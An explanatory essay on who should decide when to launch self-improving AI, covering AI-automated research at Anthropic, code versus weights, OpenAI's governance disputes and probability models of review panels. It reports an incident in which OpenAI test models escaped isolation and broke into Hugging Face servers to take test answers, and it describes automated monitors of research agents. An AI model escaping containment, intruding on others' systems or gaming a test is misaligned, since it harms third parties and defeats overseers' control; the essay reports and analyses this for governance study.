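# Who should decide when to launch a self-improving AI, and what open-source development changes

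## What counts as launching a self-improving AI

Recursive self-improvement means using an AI system to build a more capable one, which then helps build the next. Anyone who thinks this process could run fast or go badly has to say who decides when it starts. Some argue that the project's director should not decide alone, because a mistake could be large and permanent. Others reply that once the project's code is open, anyone can run the system, so restricting one director changes little.

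Members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argued in nearly these terms in late 2010. Their example was the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that hoped to build a safe self-improving AI. The AI researcher Goertzel had rejected the institute's premises that October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). Much of the discussion assumed that somebody would finish a single program on a particular day and switch it on once. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) still used this picture. It describes a careful Dr. Good, who works out the principles of AI but holds off from building it, and a hasty Dr. Amoral, who only has to pick up the published work and start.

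AI companies in 2026 don't work like that. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and its staff were using such models to speed up work on later ones. No single day in that process looks like the launch. People make several decisions at different times and on different evidence, and some are much easier to reverse than others.

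### How much of AI development AI now does

The term "recursive self-improvement" covers everything from a programmer pasting in a few lines of code written by a model to a model designing, training and deploying its successor with nobody involved. People disagree about whether the process "has started" partly because they use the term for different points on this range. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and the company wrote that it had not yet reached that point. The National Law Review describes recursive self-improvement as already emerging across the industry.

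Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as railways were when they carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. Ball knows of no historical case of strong recursion, and he thinks handing AI companies over to AI would be a bad idea however useful it proved.

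Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale from the research group Epoch AI that covers the cases in between, with levels of automation from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, no AI is used. At AL3, the AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At AL5, with no human involved, it finds the problem, plans a solution, builds and tests it, and puts it into use.

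Anthropic placed itself on this scale in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at the collaborating level or above, and none of the measured work had reached AL5. The company derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, using an index it calls a prototype, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

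The people supervising AI research at Anthropic still set the tasks and judge the results, but they can't be watching most of the steps. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by taking actions on a computer) were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or a little over 20,000. A second automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a human.

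For now, people still choose what to work on. In one experiment that Anthropic describes, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but humans picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

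A second test measures judgement more directly. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had steered a session in the wrong direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate model, which could see how each session ended, judged the AI's suggestion better than the human's 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model in November 2025. Because Anthropic chose moments when the human had gone wrong, the result doesn't show whether the models have better judgement overall, but the increase suggests their judgement may be improving.

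In October, the American policy research organisation RAND concluded that no disclosed system in the industry sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*). This conclusion covers only disclosed systems, and the paper notes a lack of systematic reporting on how much of their AI research and development the leading companies have automated, or how much AI-generated ideas improve their models.

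On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the best outside look at a single company, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff spent 11 weeks on internal data and conducted about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, mainly to assist people rather than to work alone. They saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but were not confident about that.

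The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the strongest internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but progress had only doubled. Both figures can be roughly right, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still waits for experiments to finish. The productivity figure also came from informal polls, in which people who no longer work without AI guessed how productive they would be without it.

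It is harder to say how far to trust the doubling, because Anthropic could redact anything in the public version. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap. Ball objects that although METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, the companies have also enormously increased the computing power they use to run their research agents, which costs money like any other input. Ball also suspects that it is usually people who specify the "well-specified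 tasks".

The record so far seems to show that AI speeds up AI development at Anthropic a lot, though nobody outside the company can say exactly how much, and there is no public evidence of a system running the whole process. But that gap is narrowing in small steps. A company could move from AL4 to AL5 one kind of task at a time, without any step looking like a launch to the people taking it.

### Code, weights, data and compute

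Having the source code for one of today's AI systems is not enough to have the AI, although people in 2010 argued about "source code" as if it were. This affects the claim that anyone can run an open system.

Code is the text of the programs that train a model and of the usually much simpler programs that run it afterwards. Someone who has only the code can read it, look for errors and reuse the methods, but has no working model. Weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the model does its tasks well, and they hold what the model has learned. Someone who has the weights and the code to run them has the model itself and can copy it or train it further. Further training can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

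Training data is the material used to produce the weights. It includes text, images and, increasingly, practice tasks with a way to score the results. Someone who also has the code and compute can use it to train a similar model from scratch. Compute means specialised chips and the electricity to run them. It produces nothing without the other ingredients, but it limits how large a model its holder can train and how many copies they can run.

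Self-improvement needs compute both to train each new model and to run the agents that do the research. A hobbyist can run a published model that is small enough for their own machines, but can't run 30,000 copies of a leading one and train its successor. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related point in an early email that Willison (2024) quotes. He argued that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build an unsafe one. On his account, the person to worry about already has the compute but lacks the know-how.

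### Four decisions in place of one

**Starting a training run** is a decision for whoever controls enough compute, data and skilled staff. At the leading companies, that means the director and the people the director delegates to. They have the least evidence at this stage because the model does not exist yet. Developers extrapolate from smaller and earlier models; the material Anthropic showed METR included forecasts of a future model's scores. But this is also the easiest decision to reverse. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models broke into another company's systems in July. A developer can also delete a half-trained model and lose only the time and money spent on it.

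That holds as long as the model stays where its developer put it. Developers now train models partly by having them do practice tasks in simulated computer environments, so a training run can affect things outside it before it ends.

**Internal deployment**, the use of a model inside the company that made it, comes next and gets far less public attention than a product release. It is the most important decision for self-improvement, because a model can help build its successor from the day the research staff get access. The Indian Express notes that the models behind the acceleration METR measured were unreleased. One of them, Model 2, was for internal use only. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was just 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of capabilities, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress, but it made a big jump on a test of how well it could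 stand in for Anthropic's own researchers. A company that looked only at the general score could easily misjudge how much a model could help build its successor.

By this stage the company at least has a model to test. Whether it can undo the decision depends on what the model has worked on. Staff can switch the model off in minutes, but its contributions remain in the code, the training data and any later models built with them. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have an insider's access to a lab's most sensitive code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later AI systems. The lab could not reverse that influence without first noticing it. Two proposals address this stage. One is a waiting period before a new model may work on its successors. The other, from The National Law Review, is documented human approval before a model modifies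 itself or builds the next one.

Testing also counts as internal deployment, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI (2026) was measuring how well several of its models could break into computer systems, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work for the test. The test ran in an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but the models got out, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to take the answers to the test. Axios reported tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend (*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

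One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were also using that month, with more safeguards. Another was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. A rule that required examining models only before public release would not have covered the prototype. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted it, but that did not undo the intrusion. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, and OpenAI's review found that its models had also entered a small number of accounts on other services.

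Accounts differ on who noticed first. OpenAI wrote that its own security team discovered the activity, and that Hugging Face had already begun containing it when the two companies made contact. The National Law Review, describing what appears to be the same event without naming the companies, reports that the developer was unaware until one of the targets began tracking the attack. If the second version is right, the power to switch a model off was of little use until someone at OpenAI knew there was a reason to use it.

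People also disagree about what went wrong, which affects which decision they see as the mistake. OpenAI's response centred on stronger containment and monitoring, which places the error in how the company ran the test, though it also called for better alignment, meaning training models to act as their developers intend. thezvi argues in *AI #178* that the central problem arose earlier, in training, which produced models that will complete a task by means they know their users would not want, and that if necessary a developer should start training over with a new approach. The incident fits both readings, because the isolation failed and the models made heavy use of the failure.

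**Public access** means letting customers use a model that stays on the company's machines. The company makes this decision based on its own tests and some period of internal use, then soon learns more from customers. In July, users reported that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted their files. OpenAI traced the usual cause, according to thezvi, and began changing the model's instructions and adding safeguards. It could do this for every customer because all their requests still went through its servers.

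For the same reason, a company can withdraw access altogether. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, announced the launch of Claude Fable 5 on 10 June and listed it as unavailable on 16 June. By late July subscribers had it again. Offering access is the only decision to release a model to outsiders that a company can reverse, although it can't undo what people did with the model in the meantime.

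**Publication** gives up that control. Anyone with a copy of the weights or the code can publish them, including a thief or an employee who leaks them, so this is the only one of these decisions that someone else can make without the director's consent. Before publishing, the developer can have evidence as good as it would for public access, or better if it first watches how customers use the model. But if it finds a problem afterward, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it.

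Users value open weights largely for this same permanence. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and also as the end of any gatekeeping against criminals. Hugging Face benefited from this ownership while investigating the July break-in. It turned to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, because the guardrails on commercial models usually block the questions such an investigation requires, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026).

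Publishing either code or weights is permanent. But someone who downloads only the code still has to find data and compute and decide to start a training run, which takes time and money. Weights come from a model that is already trained, so anyone who downloads them can put the model to work on AI research the same day, with as much compute as they can get.

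## Why the person running the project should not decide alone

Unless some rule gives another person a say, the director makes all of these decisions except publication, which a thief or an employee can force on a company. People who object to this usually present a single argument that combines four worries: the director may make an honest mistake, may gain from a launch that harms others, may answer to nobody for the launch, or may use a system that works properly to take power. These worries rest on different premises, so a reply can answer one without answering the others.

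### Honest error

Even a director who wants only what is best for everyone can be wrong about whether the system is safe, and there are two reasons to expect the director to err towards launching.

One reason is that people judge their own work badly. Drawing on three years in OpenAI's alignment teams, Saunders argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that anyone who has worked hard to build a system and make it safe is poorly placed to think critically about how it could go wrong. He thinks it is hard to believe in the work and doubt it at the same time. If he is right, a company's own safety staff are not independent judges either.

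The other reason is a selection effect. If a hundred researchers have the same evidence but their estimates of the chance of disaster range from 1 to 50 percent, those near 50 mostly won't run the project, and many won't work on it. The person who ends up deciding will probably have a low estimate, even if the average of the hundred is about right.

OpenAI's history fits this to some degree. Saunders reports that many, perhaps all, of the people who had argued in an internal discussion against releasing models at the highest risk level had left the company by the time he wrote. Fortune (2024) reports that Jan Leike, joint head of the team working on control of very capable AI, left because management was not giving the team the resources it had promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team. But Leike went straight to Anthropic, which builds the same kind of system, and Saunders had joined OpenAI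 because he took the danger seriously. So the selection seems to favour people who hold the belief that matters most at a launch, that they and their colleagues can make AI safe, rather than people who think AI is harmless.

The usual reply is that the director knows more than anyone else. The director has seen the failed experiments and knows which tests mean something, while a less informed person with a veto will block safe systems and approve dangerous ones. Dean Ball made a version of this argument in 2026 in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. By June, Ball argues, the US government was in effect deciding which leading models the public could use, although nobody, including the officials, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Nobody Ball knew in the administration had experience of building such models. Senior officials had hired someone with that experience to run the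 government's AI testing centre, and fired them within days. Ball expected officials to refuse every request because they had no standard to apply. Ball works for OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 was under such a restriction at the time, but the points about staffing are specific enough for others to check.

This reply addresses only honest error, and even there it is a better argument about who the second judge should be than for having no second judge. Expertise would settle the matter if experts could calculate the answer. Saunders gives the example of the physicists who feared that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, and who could do calculations that ruled it out beyond reasonable doubt. He doubts that AI has any theory that would allow this. He ranks the evidence a developer might offer instead, and puts a safety argument that no independent person has examined below one in which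 independent reviewers found serious holes. When the holes are known, people can at least judge how much they matter.

### Who gains from a launch and who bears the harm

A director who estimates the risk correctly may still launch too early, because the gains and losses go to different people. As an invented example, suppose a successful launch is worth $10 billion to the company and $40 billion to the world, including the company. A failed launch does $2 trillion of damage, but the company can lose no more than the $100 billion it is worth. On average, the company gains from launching if the chance of failure is below about 9 percent, while the world gains only if it is below about 2 percent. At 5 percent, the company's expected gain is $4.5 billion and the world's expected loss is $62 billion.

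A failure that would kill everyone gives the director a strong personal reason to be careful, but that isn't enough. A person may accept a one percent risk of death for wealth and a place in history, as some mountaineers do, but the director would also be imposing that risk on eight billion other people who haven't agreed to it.

Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) raised the conflict of interest in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They cited press reports that Altman's stake in Reddit, an online forum company, rose by $69 million when OpenAI announced a partnership with it, and that OpenAI had agreed in principle to buy $51 million of chips from a startup he had invested in. They suggested that such holdings might push him to release products as fast as possible. The reports show that he could profit from OpenAI's deals, but not that he ever hurried a launch.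 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI, agreed under oath in 2026 that running an AI company for profit creates some safety risk, and that xAI has the same problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, thinks AI companies already have business reasons to be careful. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argues that a company whose product enables a damaging cyberattack faces enormous liability, and that customers punish models that behave unpredictably. After the Hugging Face break-in, he wrote, it was simply good business to give up some raw power for reliability. OpenAI provided an example within two weeks when it decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI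 holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company's reason, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

So directors can and do hold models back without being forced to. But liability is limited to what a company can pay, and in the numbers above the company already loses everything it has when a launch fails, so liability adds no further deterrent there. Customers put pressure on decisions about public access but hardly any on internal deployment, which they never see.

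A participant in the 2010 LessWrong discussion argued instead that selfishness hardly matters if the AI is safe. Such a system would do so much for everyone that even a purely selfish creator would gain little by adding a personal bonus. That small gain wouldn't justify the risk that the extra instruction might introduce a bug or that other people might discover it. This is a good argument about the AI's aims, but it has much less to do with when to launch it. A director can give a system perfectly fair aims and still launch it a year too soon, for the money or to beat a rival. The argument also assumes that the AI is already safe, so it doesn't address honest mistakes.

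### Acting for people who cannot check

In *Open Source AI* (2008), Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that the designers of a superhuman AI are agents of humanity. Experts often act on behalf of others, as legislators do for voters and executives do for shareholders. Any agent may be tempted to serve themselves instead. Transparency is an essential protection because it lets the people represented learn what the agent decides and in what circumstances. Superhuman AI would affect everyone more than any earlier technology had, so its designers, and whoever controls their resources, represent everyone's interests "whether they like it or not". Hibbard noted that law and public opinion did not recognise this, and wanted both to change.

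Hibbard's claim that AI designers are humanity's agents seems wrong as a description, because affecting people doesn't make someone their representative. A factory owner who pollutes a river has a duty not to poison the people downstream, but isn't their agent. Agents normally have someone who appointed them and can dismiss them, and humanity never appointed an AI company. The claim makes more sense as a proposal to treat AI designers like agents because the stakes are so high, but the case against a sole decider doesn't depend on that proposal. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on others owes them an account of it, and a director who decides alone and in private gives none.

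This worry remains even if the director has excellent motives, because nobody else can notice a mistake and correct it. Transparency alone doesn't fix that. Shareholders can vote out an executive when they learn of a bad decision, but the public needs a regulator, a court or an election to act on a bad launch. Hibbard relied on a broad public movement to supply the pressure. He also concluded that the design should be open source, but people can find out who approved a launch, and on what evidence, even if nobody publishes the code.

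The main objection to showing the work to others is that doing so may be dangerous. The 2010 participant who dismissed selfishness was torn. They thought bugs were a very serious risk, and that only close review by many qualified people could reduce it. But they also thought that if word got out that a powerful AI was nearly finished, outsiders who didn't understand it would interfere, and spies would target the project and might use what they stole to build a dangerous version. On balance they preferred secrecy as the default. Another participant feared politics more than theft. They thought that even if there were one solution everybody ought to accept, governments and the public would probably not agree on it, and that the resulting fight was the most likely way for a technically successful project to fail.

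Espionage is a stronger objection now than it was in 2010, because someone who steals a model's weights has the working model. Interference is harder to prevent through secrecy, since companies now announce their progress, and even the people in 2010 had noticed that they were discussing the plan in public. Saunders accepts that the risk of leaks can justify some secrecy, but not as "a trump card applicable in every circumstance". He wants secrecy to be justified by a specific threat based on active intelligence, and suggests that developers consult outsiders in advance about hypothetical cases, which reveals nothing about what they have built. The objection applies mostly to accountability to the public, and is only a weak reason against letting five cleared reviewers look for errors, though the 2010 participant may have been right that finding every bug takes many more than five.

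Committees also spread responsibility. If six people must sign, each may assume that one of the others read the test results, and afterwards nobody is clearly to blame. A director who decides alone is clearly accountable, and knowing this may make them more careful and so reduce honest mistakes. But blaming someone afterwards does little good when the harm is permanent. A committee can also avoid spreading responsibility by giving each reviewer a specific job. One can answer for the security of the weights and another for the model's behaviour under test, each in writing and each with the power to block the launch.

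### A system that works, for its owner

The last worry is that an AI that reliably does what its developer wants could let that developer control everyone else. The more reliable the AI is, the more useful it would be for this. Safety tests would not catch the problem, because the system would pass them.

Hibbard thought it important to counter the threat of a small group using AI to take dictatorial control, as well as the more familiar threat from AI itself. He contrasted AI with nuclear and biological weapons, which are useful only for killing and harming people. Those who control such weapons have reasons not to use them, since they would destroy productive capacity and lose their legitimacy. An elite that used AI selfishly would gain power without losing productive capacity. It could also use the AI to stop anyone else from building one.

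This conflicts with the 2010 claim that a creator gains little by favouring themselves. Which is right depends on what the creator wants. A sufficiently capable AI might provide health and wealth to everyone, which would leave the creator little reason to take a larger share. But one person can't have more power over other people unless others have less. The 2010 claim therefore applies much better to creators who want wealth than to those who want power over others.

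Sam Altman testified in May 2026 that he and OpenAI's other founders had started the company partly because they didn't think AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) should be under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) also reports that, by Altman's account, the other founders once asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, and Musk answered that perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman added that Musk trusted only himself to make decisions that weren't obvious to others.

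Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, so he had good reason to tell the story that way, and Musk told a similar one about him. In Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer suggested through hours of questions that Musk's concern about safety grew whenever somebody else was in charge. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* notes that each camp accused the other man of trying to take control. Neither man is a very convincing witness about the other, but both evidently thought it unsafe to let a rival decide alone.

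Handing the decision to a government instead may only change who holds the power. Richmond (2026), in *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*, reports that Ball warned in a podcast interview that the US administration's move to classify AI testing and centralise oversight within the intelligence agencies could lead to "very scary outcomes". This is a strong objection to replacing one sole decider with another. It doesn't apply in the same way to a rule that requires both the company and an outside body to agree, provided that the outside body can refuse a launch but can't order one.

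### Examining the work and consenting to the launch

People often confuse two proposals. One is that outsiders should examine the system while the developers build it. The other is that somebody besides the director must agree before anyone launches it. A developer can adopt either without the other.

In a 2010 discussion, participants disagreed about whether to examine a self-improving AI during development or just before launch. One asked another whether they would really leave the Singularity Institute unsupervised throughout its work and then want an examination before launch. A third thought that examining the system during the work would be easier and would save more lives, since people a beneficial AI could have saved would die each day it was delayed. They opposed pausing a finished project for inspection if people could inspect it during the work. Another participant wanted a say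 at the end and would not give the go-ahead based only on the developer's word that the AI was safe.

Examination helps most with honest mistakes. Reviewers who watch the work as it happens can catch errors while they are still easy to fix, and they learn enough to judge the result. But a director who gains from launching can read their report and launch anyway. Requiring someone else's consent guards against that, and against a seizure of power, because that person can refuse. Consent is a weak check, though, if the person giving it first sees the system on the day of the decision, because they have to rely on the director's description of it.

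The proposal to examine a system in operation also depends on someone still being able to stop it if they find a fault. That may be possible for a chatbot on a company's own servers, but in 2010 people disputed whether it would be possible for a self-improving AI, and it is not possible once a model's weights are published.

By Saunders's account, OpenAI's first framework for catastrophic risks let others examine a release decision but not block it. The first draft didn't say whether the company would release a model it knew was at the highest level of risk, and a senior executive asked, in effect, whether there might be situations where one would want to. After Saunders and others objected, OpenAI committed not to release models at the top two levels unless it could first reduce the risk. But the chief executive remained the main judge of whether it had done so, and he could override the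 opinion of the safety advisory group.

### OpenAI in 2022 and 2023

On paper, OpenAI had considerable accountability at the time. A nonprofit board oversaw the company and could dismiss its chief executive. In May 2023, Altman told senators that the nonprofit governed OpenAI and was responsible for governing AGI. He said that Microsoft, despite investing billions, had no board seat and did not control the company (*Testimony of Sam Altman Before the US Senate*). OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint deployment safety board to review new models and features before release.

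The earliest dispute is about what that joint board approved. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from insiders who spoke to a reporter, not from sworn testimony.

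The Indian test also dates from 2022. Warren and Trahan, relying on the *New York Times*, report that Microsoft tried out the unreleased GPT-4 in a version of its Bing search engine in India before the safety board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and reporters pressed the company. Neither they nor Hagey says that Altman ordered the test, but Hagey criticizes him for not telling OpenAI's directors about it. Because the two companies shared one safety board, it was probably easy for each to treat the missing approval as the other's responsibility.

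Sworn testimony supports a third episode. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified that Altman once told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Musk's lawyer made what appears to be the same allegation about GPT-4 Turbo. Altman, also under oath, rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and called himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson. When the lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, he conceded that there had surely been times in his life when he had not, according to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

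These accounts matter for accountability, but they don't show that Altman misjudged the risk, because none of them connects a skipped review to any serious harm. An approval rule protects nobody if the people relying on it can't find out whether the approval took place. Former board member Tasha McCauley described a similar problem in a deposition reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026). She explained that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the board members "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Altman's superior knowledge of the project made him hard to check, even though such knowledge is supposed to be the reason for letting a project's leader decide.

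Musk's side called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as a paid expert on nonprofits. Schizer was asked to assume that the GPT-4 Turbo allegation was true, and he thought a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. OpenAI's lawyer objected that he knew nothing about AI technology, and he answered that he didn't need to in order to know what a board's duties are. He seems right about that narrow question, because a person can ask whether the review took place without the technical knowledge needed to judge whether GPT-4 Turbo was safe.

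The board eventually dismissed Altman in November 2023 and made Murati interim chief executive. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports Ilya Sutskever's testimony that he spent about a year collecting evidence for the board of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he confirms that he sent the resulting 52-page memo only to the independent directors. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* lists the six board members, who included Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. Toner testified that the dismissal had no single cause, and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

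Altman's removal lasted a few days. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report based on Forbes, describes how it was reversed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, publicly offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Hundreds of employees signed a petition for his return. Murati testified that the company was in catastrophic danger of falling apart and that she feared its researchers would leave for competitors. Sutskever also signed the petition, and later said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman came back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

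*Scientific American*'s opinion piece took this as proof that a nonprofit board can't withstand that much money. Money clearly mattered, since Microsoft could offer the entire staff new jobs. But by Hagey's account, the directors had also failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go. Saunders came away with no confidence in either side. Dismissing the chief executive would also have put the whole company at risk almost regardless of who was involved, so the directors could hardly do it over one missing approval. A veto over a single release would have been a much smaller step, and employees would have had less reason to revolt against it. The joint safety board was supposed to have something like this veto, but the directors couldn't be sure that its decisions reached them accurately.

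The courts have not settled who was telling the truth about the approvals. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that he planned to appeal. The suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the judge had told the lawyers at the outset that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI. Several of those involved did testify under oath, but more than three years after the test in India. The public had been using GPT-4 since 2023, so no finding about its approval could have changed the decision to launch it.

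## How the number of deciders changes the odds of a bad launch

Adding a person to a launch decision can make a bad launch less likely if that person can refuse, as OpenAI's joint safety board could on paper, because they might catch a mistake the others missed. But if the new person has their own copy of the system and can start it, a bad launch can become more likely, since they might wrongly decide to launch even when everyone else holds back.

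### The two formulas

Suppose an AI system is unsafe, and each person who judges it has a probability *p* = 0.1 of wrongly thinking it safe. Assume for now that different people's mistakes are independent. A director who decides alone then launches the system with probability 0.1.

If a launch needs the agreement of *n* people, an unsafe system gets through only when all of them are wrong. If each person is wrong independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is *p*ⁿ. For three people and *p* = 0.1, it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. A majority rule is less strict, because two wrong votes out of three are enough to launch the system. Exactly two people can be wrong in three ways, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. Adding these to the 0.001 chance that all three are wrong gives a 0.028 chance of an unsafe launch.

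Suppose *n* parties each have the system and can launch it without asking anybody. It stays off only if all of them judge correctly, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one launches is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten parties this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.651. None of the ten is more careless than the lone director, but the group is more than six times as likely to launch.

The people who want a panel and the people who say a panel is pointless once the code is open can both be reasoning correctly, because they are considering different cases. Suppose each of n deciders independently has probability p of wrongly choosing to launch. If all of them must agree, the probability of a bad launch is pⁿ. If any one of them can launch alone, as when the code is open, it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

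### Restricting one developer out of several

When only some of the parties are under a panel, both formulas apply. If the developer needs three people to agree before launching, but nine other parties can each launch on their own, the system stays off with probability 0.999 × 0.9⁹, or 0.387. The risk is therefore 0.613, compared with 0.651 without the panel. With only one other party, the panel reduces the risk much more, from 0.19 to 0.101.

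The reduction is always 0.099, the difference in risk between the lone director and the panel, multiplied by the chance that nobody else launches, which is 0.9 with one other party and 0.387 with nine. The claim that restricting one developer changes little is therefore about right when there are nine other parties but wrong when there is one. The number of other parties depends on who has the compute as well as who has the code.

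The usual argument also leaves out that each additional party brought under a panel like this lowers the risk by more than the one before. In this calculation, the first lowers it by 3.8 percentage points and the last by 9.8, because by then nobody else is free to make the same mistake. With all ten under panels, the risk would be about 0.01. Restricting developers one at a time therefore looks least worthwhile at the start, even when restricting all of them would remove nearly all the risk.

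These figures measure whether anyone ever launches, not when. A launch by the tenth party three years from now counts the same as a launch by the first party tomorrow, even though three years of safety research might have made the system safe.

### Holding back a safe system

Panels can also reject safe systems. Suppose each person has a 20 percent chance of rejecting a safe system. A lone director launches it 80 percent of the time. A three-member panel launches it 51 percent of the time (0.8³) if the vote must be unanimous, and 90 percent of the time if a majority is enough.

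| Who can launch | Chance of launching an unsafe system | Chance of launching a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| One decider | 10% | 80% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 90% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 51% |
| Any of ten, acting alone | 65% | almost 100% |

On these numbers, a majority of three does better than a lone director with both unsafe and safe systems, so the case for a second and third opinion doesn't depend on valuing caution over progress. The case for unanimity does, because a unanimous panel stops 27 more of every thousand unsafe systems than a majority would, but also 384 more of every thousand safe ones.

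In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) tries to estimate what people lose by waiting to launch superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal if untreated. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful launch, then launching at once gives them a longer expected life than never launching, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent.

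A panel that refuses a system usually postpones it rather than banning it forever, so Bostrom's results on delay matter more here. In his simplest model with a choice of date, the best time to wait is

t = ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] / r

where p₀ is today's risk of catastrophe, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, a starting risk of 5 percent means launching immediately, 20 percent means waiting about eight months, and 50 percent means waiting more than nine years. Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after a capable system exists, because researchers can then study the real thing. He recommends developing it quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, with the length depending on test results.

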